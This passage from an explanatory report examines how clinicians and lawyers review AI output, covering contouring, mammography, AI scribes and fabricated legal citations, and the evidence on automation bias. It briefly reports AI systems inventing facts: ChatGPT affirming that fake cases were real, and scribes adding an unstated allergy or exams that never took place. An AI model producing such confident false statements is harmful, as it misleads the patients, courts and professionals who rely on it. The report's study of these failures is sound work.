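Guberina and colleagues chose patches with large deviations, so their 30% figure does not apply to a typical contour. Large errors should be easier to see, but the algorithms probably disagree most where the anatomy is hardest to read. On the rest of the surface, the two algorithms' contours were typically 1.8 mm apart. Corrections closed only about a quarter of that gap, though a physician may reasonably leave a gap that small uncorrected.

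Merging all 13 physicians' corrected contours into a consensus still left about 62% of the original error. The physicians had started from the same draft, so they tended to err in the same direction. Hospitals that build their reference contours by editing AI drafts will therefore overestimate how accurate the AI is.

A wide margin around the target gives some protection from errors that reviewers leave in. With a 3 mm margin, the tissue that the usually worse algorithm left out would have received less than 95% of the intended dose in 38% of the patches. The consensus contour lowered that to 23%, and a 7 mm margin lowered it to 8%. The affected areas were typically only 1.4% of the target. But a wider margin irradiates more healthy tissue, and departments adopt adaptive radiotherapy largely to use narrower ones.

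The third test compares people's corrections with what they would have drawn themselves. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, asked two oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, to contour the prostate and nearby organs by hand. Two months later the same oncologists edited a commercial model's contours of the same patients. A panel of three specialists then agreed on reference contours. The results for the prostate, from 25 patients, were:

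| Contour | Dice score against the panel | 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Model, unedited | 0.74 | 9.7 mm |
| First oncologist, by hand | 0.85 | 5.8 mm |
| First oncologist, editing the model's contour | 0.81 | 8.3 mm |
| Second oncologist, by hand | 0.83 | 5.4 mm |
| Second oncologist, editing the model's contour | 0.80 | 11.8 mm |

Both oncologists' edits improved the model's overlap with the reference, but the edited contours were less accurate than those the oncologists had drawn unaided. On the Hausdorff measure, the second oncologist's edited contours were further from the reference than the model's unedited ones.

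Yet the two oncologists agreed much more closely with each other when they started from the model's draft. The Dice score between their prostate contours rose from 0.78 to 0.89. A department that judged quality by agreement between staff would conclude that the software had helped, although both oncologists' contours had moved away from the panel's.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that automation bias may explain this, or that the oncologists may have seen the remaining errors and judged them too small to affect treatment. Nobody asked the oncologists for their reasons, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also involved only two people and one product, and the manual contours always came first.

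The two dose calculations don't settle the matter, because neither gives the dose that the actual prostate would receive from a plan based on an edited contour. In the first, the researchers made a new plan for each set of contours, and every plan met the hospital's criteria. But a plan that fits a wrong contour will usually look fine when staff judge it by that contour. In the second, the researchers measured how well the plan for the panel's contours covered the others. It often covered the edited contours better than the manual ones, partly because the edited contours were too small in the middle of the prostate, and a smaller region is easier to cover.

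For the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, the edited contours were about as accurate as the manual ones, or better. Both have clear edges on a CT scan, so a reviewer can see where the line should go. The edge of the prostate is less distinct. The bladder target in Essen was harder still to outline, because it can include surrounding tissue where microscopic tumour may have spread, which no scan shows. This may partly explain why clinicians removed most of the OSAIRIS errors but corrected so little in Essen, although the two studies also measured different things. The argument that people can correct an opaque model's contours is much stronger for a thigh bone than for the edge of a tumour.

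### Falling edit rates

A department can easily record how much its staff change each contour. If they change less over time, the software may be working well, or staff may be relying on it too much. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from a European society for imaging informatics, warns that automation bias could be at work if an unchanged model's Dice score rises while radiologists spend less time adjusting its contours (Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025).

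Suppose a model gets 20% of contours wrong, and staff notice and edit 80% of those, which is 16% of all contours. If a year later they notice only 40% of the errors, they edit 8% of all contours. The share of contours that go into planning with an error has then risen from 4% to 12%, even though the lower edit rate makes the model look twice as good.

Reviewers may also make fewer edits for good reasons, such as clearer scans or having learned which changes don't affect the dose. To tell good reasons from bad ones, a department needs information that doesn't depend on those edits. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends testing the model at least once a year on a fixed library of local scans whose results the department already knows. If the model scores the same as before while edits fall, either the staff or the patients have changed. The department can then find out which by planting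 errors, because this tests the reviewers directly.

The model's performance can also decline if a scanner software update slightly alters the images, or if the department starts treating patients who differ from those in the training data. If the errors grow gradually, staff may get used to them and not report the change. The guidance calls this review fatigue. It is particularly harmful with a systematic error, which affects patient after patient in the same direction.

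Feedback to staff may counteract it. The guidance suggests that departments keep a list of the model's common errors, train new users on examples of bad contours and discuss poor results at meetings. Staff will probably edit more at first, even though the model is no worse than before, so a manager would be wrong to read the rising edit rate as a failure of the software. Feedback may also teach people to look for known errors and miss new ones. None of these studies measured how much feedback helps.

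Retraining a model on corrected contours carries a different risk, because the corrections may be incomplete. Chupetlovska and colleagues recommend retraining on contours corrected by radiologists and expect this to reduce the need for further correction. If the radiologists correct only 30% of a systematic error, as in Essen, the other 70% will remain in the new training data. The retrained model may then need fewer edits partly because reviewers have come to accept its usual errors. At least some of the training contours should therefore come from people who drew them without seeing a draft.

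### Uncertainty maps, error-detection software and checklists

Reviewers might do better if they knew where a contour was most likely to be wrong. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) trained ten versions of a model on overlapping parts of the data from 434 prostate patients. They coloured each point of a new scan by how much the ten versions disagreed about it. Four experienced oncologists edited the contours of 35 patients without this uncertainty map, then edited the same contours with it at least four weeks later.

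Three of the four oncologists worked faster with the map, saving between 14% and 33% of their time. The fourth only estimated the time, giving seven minutes per patient in both rounds. On the prostate contours, the map's clearest effect was that the oncologists made half as many changes where it showed low uncertainty. The researchers had expected it to draw attention to areas of high uncertainty. There was no clear pattern for the rectum.

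Making fewer changes is an improvement only if the contours are correct where the model's estimated uncertainty is low, and Rogowski and colleagues did not test whether the oncologists caught more errors. For one patient, an oncologist changed the prostate contour considerably without the map and hardly at all with it. Either the first set of changes was unnecessary, or the map led the oncologist to leave an error uncorrected. The contours were also good to begin with. All the oncologists used the map second, so practice may explain some of the time saved.

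The ten versions share most of their training data, so they can all make the same mistake, and the map can show no uncertainty where they are wrong. The map may help staff use limited time well, but it could make them less likely to find errors in areas shown as certain, which are the errors they most need to find. One of the oncologists worried that inexperienced colleagues would hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas. A trial with errors planted in both certain and uncertain areas would test whether the map has this effect.

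Software can also look for errors directly. Without a reference contour, it can check every patient for a missing slice, a hole in an organ or a detached fragment. It can also flag an organ of unusual volume, though some patients' organs really are unusual. But AI contours tend to be smooth and plausible in shape, and a smooth contour that is a centimetre too short passes all these tests. Arjmandi and colleagues recommend automated tools that search for outliers, but they did not test any. Like the uncertainty map, such a tool could do harm if staff took the absence of a warning as proof that the contour was right.

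The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance relies mainly on careful human review. It says departments should test a model on at least 20 local patients for each treatment protocol before using it. This will expose an organ that the model usually draws badly, but an error that affects one patient in 100 has an 82% chance of not appearing among 20. The guidance says that only a clinician's review can catch one-off failures in daily use. Reviewers should check each structure on every slice and in all three planes, with image settings that suit the organ. The guidance also suggests checklists to guard against automation bias, and protected time for reviewing.

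The advice to go through every slice should help a reviewer find a missing piece of bowel. It will be less help to a physician who has already seen that the contour is wrong but moves it only part of the way. Hiding the draft and having someone draw the doubtful region from scratch is a more promising way to address this anchoring. The guidance recommends that staff keep drawing some cases by hand, mainly to maintain their skills. These cases could also show how far edited contours differ from independent ones.

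Checking every organ on every slice could use up much of the time the software saves. Staff can reduce the work by concentrating on the target and the organs beside it, provided they know roughly where the high dose will fall.

### Whether an interpretable model would have helped

None of these studies included an interpretable AI model that draws contours directly, so whether one would have helped can only be inferred from the kinds of error that people missed. In the OSAIRIS exercise, the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so seeing the model's reasoning would have helped only if a reviewer had noticed that it didn't match the contour.

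The Essen study comes closer to testing this. One of its three methods aligned the scans and copied the contour across, which is very easy to understand. The average correction of about 30% includes drafts from this method and the two more complicated ones. The method's simplicity does not seem to have protected the physicians from anchoring, but they didn't know which method had produced each draft, so they couldn't use their understanding of it.

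Knowing that the software had copied the contour might have helped them. A physician who knows this can look for errors where a fuller bladder would push the target outwards, because a copied contour doesn't account for bladder filling since the first scan. An interpretable model could similarly raise the detection rate by helping people see where it is likely to fail. They could also learn this from a list of the model's common errors, as the Royal College recommends, without understanding how the model works. But such a list covers only failures that someone has already found, while a reviewer who understands the method can predict new ones.

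A clinician who knows why a contour is wrong still has to work out where the correct one should go. To do that, the physicians in Essen needed a better view of the target, and the oncologists in the prostate study might have done better without seeing a draft at all. A more accurate model would have produced better contours in either study, whether or not it was interpretable. In the NHS departments, contours from an interpretable model would still have waited for the next review session.

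Interpretability would probably be more useful for maintaining the model than for checking individual patients' contours. Suppose the annual test shows that rectal contours have worsened since a scanner update. With a black box, the department can report the decline to the manufacturer, stop using those contours or wait for a new version. If staff could see that the model had relied on a texture that the update removed, they could restore the old image settings and predict which other organs to check.

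## Reading scans for a diagnosis

A reviewer can check a model's contour against the edge of the organ on the scan, but to check a label such as "probably malignant", a radiologist has to make the diagnosis again. She works from the same shadow on the mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) that the model analysed, and this takes about as long as reading the scan without help. She learns whether she was right only later, when a pathologist examines biopsy tissue or when the patient stays free of cancer for years.

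Software that only marks suspicious regions is easier to check than software that gives a diagnosis. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that this may be why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a marked region quickly, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. This advantage applies only to regions the software marks. If it marks nothing, the radiologist has to search the whole image to find out whether it missed something.

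### Wrong advice on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, and the grade helps determine next steps, such as a biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

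| Radiologists | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The formula for residual error shows that these reviews achieved little. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade 19.8% of the time when the advice was wrong (the product $dc$), and a wrong grade 20.3% of the time when it was right ($f$). If 30% of suggestions were wrong, about 38% of their final grades would be wrong, compared with 30% if they copied the advice. Very experienced radiologists would get about 29% wrong, barely better than copying. This rough calculation counts being off by one grade as a full error.

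The experiment compares right advice with wrong advice, rather than with no advice. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The high error rate could have made the bias look smaller than it would be in a clinic, because radiologists who spot several bad suggestions may become suspicious.

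*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, lists some safeguards that Dratsch proposed but the experiment did not test. They include showing how confident the system is and making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a real product and included unaided readings. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the software, then again with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the software missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it.

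In another 14 cases, the software had raised a false alarm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the software, compared with 21% without it. They could reject a false mark, but when the software missed a cancer, there was no mark to draw their attention. Both changes could also have occurred because the readers had become more reluctant to call women back in the second round. The researchers had also filled the test set with the software's mistakes, which readers would meet much less often in practice.

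### Following and rejecting advice

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans to read with and without a commercial detection program, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the program marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. In 63% of their ratings of these false marks' locations without the program, the three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm. With the program, that fell to 23%, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 63% of their ratings with or without the program.

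The program also raised the share of aneurysms that the inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%, and every group read faster with it. These benefits may justify a few unnecessary MRI scans. But only about 2% of people have an aneurysm, compared with at least half of the patients in this study, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of the marks in routine use. The study's reference diagnoses were also judgements, agreed on by two senior neuroradiologists. Only one patient had undergone the more definitive test, in which doctors X-ray the arteries after injecting dye.

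Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk of ignoring a real abnormality. A radiologist who follows up a false mark for this reason has noticed the error but not corrected it, so the repair rate falls even though the detection rate does not, and more training in reading scans would not help.

Breast screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used either an AI model or one of five radiologists as the first reader. Four other radiologists then reviewed the first reader's marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The 220 women had 95 cancers between them, far more than in ordinary screening. Counting each breast separately, the second readers made 1,760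 reviews:

| First reading | Number | What the second readers did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Removed 193 |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | Added 55 false alarms |
| Correctly marked a cancer | 316 | Dismissed 13 |

These numbers combine human and AI first readings. Review reduced the errors from 446 to 301, or from 25% of readings to 17%. The second readers corrected 48% of the wrong readings but introduced errors into 5% of the correct ones. At those rates, review would add more errors than it removed if the first reader's error rate were below about 10%. Review also made only a small difference to the number of cancers detected, because the second readers found 20 but dismissed 13.

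The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. The second readers also corrected about 40% more errors when they knew whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist. They had read a summary of the AI's performance and common failures beforehand, which may have helped.

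This is the opposite of automation bias, but it also led to errors, because the AI had correctly marked all 13 of the dismissed cancers. Nor did the scepticism offset the AI's extra false alarms. The final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did.

The second readers removed 63% of the AI's false alarms on coarse calcium deposits, 46% of those on fine deposits and 21% of those on benign masses. A radiologist can often recognise a coarse deposit as harmless by its appearance, but a mass may need a biopsy. So even within one kind of scan, people leave more of the AI's errors uncorrected when they would need a later test to identify them.

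The cardiologists in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* also rejected some good advice. The software flagged all 100 severe cases among 200 echocardiograms, but the cardiologists caught only 84% of them with its advice and 79% without it. That difference could be due to chance. They mostly made mistakes when the valve was very narrow but the pressure difference across it, a usual sign of severity, was low.

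One cardiologist became less accurate on these low-pressure cases with the advice. The paper is inconsistent about whether this reader's overall accuracy worsened or stayed the same. The average improvement is statistically significant without this reader, but the researchers decided on that exclusion after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence that the advice helps. Following the software every time would not have been safe either, because it also gave 18 of the 50 moderate cases a high probability of being severe. At least one author lists the software's maker as an affiliation.

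An interpretable model might have done just as well. The software works from measurements rather than images, and the researchers defined severe stenosis by valve area, blood speed and pressure difference. A short rule using those three numbers could probably reproduce much of the diagnosis. A cardiologist could check each number against the recording and see why a case with a low pressure difference still counted as severe.

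### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that they seldom see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American hospital over nine months, so that about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed at the hospital.

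The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the radiologists knew they were in an experiment. But Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated when they think the patients are real. Other experiments show the same pattern. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and become less willing to report something ambiguous.

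These experiments measured missed targets, not missed model errors. The effect probably carries over, because a person checking a good model is also searching for something rare. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and reviewers miss 12% of errors when they are common and 30% when they are rare. In 1,000 cases, the number of missed errors falls from 12 to 3, so patients are still better off with the better model. But the reviewers now catch 7 errors instead of 88 for the same amount of searching. If they also wrongly change more than 7 of the 990 correct outputs, they add more errors than they remove.

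When disease is rare, readers may also change fewer correct outputs to wrong ones. In the hospital experiment, false alarms were less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though the difference could be due to chance.

Software that marks suspicious regions can make the problem worse when it fails. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, call this over-reliance, in which people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect of rarity particularly stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases caught no more targets than having two people screen.

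Searching the image before seeing the software's marks may help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people who searched first missed fewer targets, with no increase in false alarms. Kim and colleagues had told their readers to look at the marks first, which may have made the bias stronger. But a radiologist who searches first has to do the whole reading unaided, so the software saves her no time.

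### The Swedish screening trial

Researchers can also measure how often the model and the radiologists make mistakes when working together, without judging whether each output was correct. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial did this at four sites in southwest Sweden. An earlier report, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), lists the sites, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

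The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, on high-scoring mammograms, the model's marks.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The detection rates below come from Sánchez's summary of the earlier report.

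| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial tested whether using the AI raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with the AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI therefore narrowly passed the test, but the trial does not show that it reduced interval cancers.

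Such a trial can justify using an opaque model even if nobody checks each score. Random assignment should have made the groups of women alike except in how radiologists read their mammograms. The results reflect both the model's errors and how radiologists reacted to them. If low scores had made radiologists careless, the cancers they missed would have tended to raise the interval-cancer rate. Researchers can wait two years to find out whether the scores were right, which a radiologist reading a scan can't do. Alex John London's defence of opaque models in medicine relies on this kind of testing.

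The trial does not justify removing radiologists, because at least one read every mammogram. Its results also apply only to this way of using AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, covers two other prospective trials. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and in the other it assisted a single radiologist. The meta-analysis gives a combined result for the three trials but advises against using it, because the trials addressed different questions.

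The higher sensitivity may also overstate the benefit. Sensitivity is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, which for the AI group is $6.4/(6.4+1.55)$, or 80.5%. Screening with AI detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced after the follow-up period, but others might never have caused harm, and finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. Sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancers alone, which is reassuring, but as Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor the detection of harmless cancers.

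### New scanners, new populations and new versions

A model's trial results may not hold when conditions change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography model on 115,973 old mammograms from five NHS screening services. With more than three years of follow-up, the model caught 54% of cancers and the first human reader caught 44%. The researchers then ran the model at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the score above which the model flagged a mammogram as suspicious.

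The model can change too. The Swedish trial enrolled its last women in 2022, and by the time its interval-cancer results were published in 2026, a newer version of its model existed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. The trial did not test how radiologists behave with the new scores, even though they look like an improvement. A hospital that updates will therefore rely partly on evidence about a different model, but waiting for a trial of every version would mean always using old software.

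Even a very large trial reveals little about rare groups. The AI group had roughly 420 cancers, including interval cancers. If one type made up 1% of them, there would be about four cases, and the model could miss them all without noticeably changing the overall result.

Radiologists may not notice such failures either. In an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that an update to the software or the mammography machine can change a system's performance. Even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook the change, so she recommends regular local audits.

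An audit based on interval cancers takes years, so a clinic also needs earlier warnings. It can track the share of mammograms to which the AI gives its top score, which requires no biopsies. If that share doubles in the week after a new scanner arrives, the scanner is a more likely cause than a sudden rise in cancer. The clinic can return to double reading for everyone while it investigates.

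## Drafted messages to patients and court filings

Drafted text is usually easier to check than a model's diagnosis from a scan, because a radiologist often can't tell from the scan whether the diagnosis is right. A lawyer can find out in a minute or two whether a cited case exists, and a doctor can compare a drafted reply with the patient's message and medical record. Yet invented cases keep reaching judges, and doctors given faulty drafts in a simulation missed most of the errors.

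### How the software writes a reply or a visit note

A language model drafts both the messages and the filings. It is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. To answer a patient, the model takes in the patient's message, often with parts of the medical record, and writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time. The doctor then edits the reply and sends it.

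For visit notes, doctors use a program called an ambient scribe. It records the conversation, transcribes it, and has a language model rewrite the transcript as a note for the doctor to sign.

The model generates words that fit the context, and a wrong dose can fit a sentence as well as the right one. Proofreading therefore finds few of the errors that matter. To check a draft properly, the doctor has to compare it with the patient's message, the record or the recording.

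### False statements and omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. One AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and a panel of AI models rejected any finding that it could defensibly refute. After this filtering, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right, the figure was 24.8%.

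A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, but the total depends heavily on the panel's instructions. In a sample of the suspected errors, the panel accepted 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The researchers also run an AI-evaluation product.

Some of the errors were false statements. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe entered a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed this might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

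A reader can at least question a false statement, because it is on the page. But "allergic to aspirin" looks the same whether or not it is true. In this case, the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording, so someone would have to ask the patient again to check it.

When a draft omits something, the reader has no text to question. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient but kept the advice that followed from it. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this study and 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. Fox and colleagues think different reviewing standards could explain much of the gap.

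Some details missing from the note are also missing from the recording. In The Hospitalist, the AI researcher Maxim Topaz points out that a scribe can document only what someone says aloud. If a doctor feels a lump and doesn't mention it, she can add it to the note only from memory.

### What doctors catch

Biro and co-authors (2025) tested how well doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a drafted reply, and put errors in four of the replies. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One reply misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

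The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor caught all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Review therefore reduced the share of faulty messages from 22% to about 15%, assuming that the doctors introduced no errors into the correct drafts.

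At least 65% of the doctors missed the error in each faulty draft, but at most 45% sent the draft unedited. So at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful review would misjudge these doctors.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro's doctors caught omissions and false statements at similar rates, about a quarter to a third of each. Omissions might still be harder to catch, since the doctor has to notice what is absent, but four errors are too few to settle the question. The simulation also can't show how many doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft, because every message came with one.

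Ninety per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

The most important measure for AI-drafted visit notes is how many errors remain after the doctor signs. Sorin and Klang (2026) object in *AI Scribe Safety* that evaluations concentrate on the first draft, even though other staff and programs later copy and summarise the signed note, which spreads its mistakes. For example, in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had 31 physicians rate 356 AI-generated notes. More than 80% were free of significant errors, but a few had errors that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected them. The study does not show how many such errors remain in signed notes.

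*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is encouraging, but older dictation software tends to fail by transcribing the wrong word, which can look odd in the sentence. A language model's errors usually read smoothly, so reviewers may catch fewer of them.

Doctors correct facts as well as style. In the 200 patient encounters covered by *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, edits most often concerned test and procedure orders, symptoms, prescriptions and diagnoses. But habits vary widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, and 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% said they corrected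 a tenth or less. Some in this last group may have better software or simpler consultations, but others are probably signing notes with errors.

A doctor who signs a visit note was present at the visit, but the doctors in Biro's study had never met their fictitious patients, so the study's detection rate may underestimate how often doctors catch errors in notes. However, memory becomes less reliable as the day goes on, and a doctor who reads a plausible note at 6 p.m. may remember the morning's visit as the note describes it.

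### Invented court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls assuming at the time that the publicity would stop many other lawyers from making the same mistake.

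Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 in December 2025, so the number of cases tripled in less than ten months.

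These figures do not give a detection rate, because the database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out errors that lawyers fixed before filing and errors nobody noticed. Many of the people in it represented themselves and may not know how to look up a case. The growth may partly reflect wider use of AI and more suspicious judges.

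The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a sanction from May 2026 that shows how little some lawyers check AI output. A law clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft of a brief written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. A federal judge in Louisiana then found seven more quotations that were either absent from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

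Like the lawyer in *Mata*, the Louisiana lawyer asked the chatbot to check its own work. Neither man checked the output against the actual case law. The lawyer in *Mata* could have looked up the cases and found that they did not exist, and the Louisiana lawyer could have searched the decisions for the quotations.

How long a check takes depends on the error:

| Error in the brief | What the lawyer has to do |
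|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look it up |
| The quotation is not in the decision | Open the decision and search for the words |
| The decision does not support the argument | Read the decision |
| The brief leaves out an important unfavourable case | Research the question again |

Charlotin records filings that invent cases, misquote them or misrepresent them. Only the first two errors can reliably be checked quickly. If a draft leaves out a relevant case, there is no citation to look up. The opposing lawyer may point out the omission, but a patient reading a doctor's message doesn't have that safeguard.

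A filing can misstate the evidence as well as the case law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports on a filing in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony. The lawyer would have needed to read the trial record to catch the error.

### Why people skip a cheap check

Checking uses up some of the time these tools save. Across five American hospitals, AI scribes were associated with 16 minutes less documentation a day, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that is 48 seconds per patient. Replaying one 15-minute visit would use up nearly the whole day's saving, so the cost condition from the first section rules out routine checks against the full recording. A doctor interviewed by TechTarget also warns that expectations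 of greater efficiency may bring clinicians more work, leaving them less time for review.

Drafted replies may not save time even when the checking is light. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing.

Haste can also keep lawyers from checking AI output. National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) describes a lawyer with forty years of experience who was rushing to draft a motion over a weekend. He asked Microsoft Copilot for supporting cases and cited them in the filing without checking that they existed.

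A fluent draft also looks finished. A person who gives a precise quotation with a page number has usually read the source. A language model can produce both without any source, and Charlotin notes that legal citations are easy to fake because they follow a fixed format.

Most drafts are also correct, so a reader who checks one usually finds nothing wrong. Biro and co-authors suggest that this made the doctors in their study less vigilant, much as radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. Fourteen of the 18 drafts in the study had no planted error. Errors may be rarer in practice, which could make doctors even less alert to them.

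Modest fines may do little to make lawyers check AI-drafted briefs. As a rough calculation, suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $400 an hour needs an hour to check a brief's citations. If a $1,000 fine were the only consequence, checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught with an invented case exceeded 40%. Sanctions can be far larger, and KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports one of $109,700 in Oregon. A sanction that large would make checking worthwhile at any chance above about 0.4%, even ignoring the damage to the lawyer's reputation. But a lawyer who believes the output is accurate, as the one in Louisiana did, will see no risk of being sanctioned.

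### Making the check easier

Fox and colleagues tested whether a second AI model could find errors in a visit note by comparing it with the visit's transcript. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. Random guessing would rate the flawed note lower half the time. Eight versions of the checker rated it lower for 79–94% of added or altered statements, but for only 50–63% of omissions.

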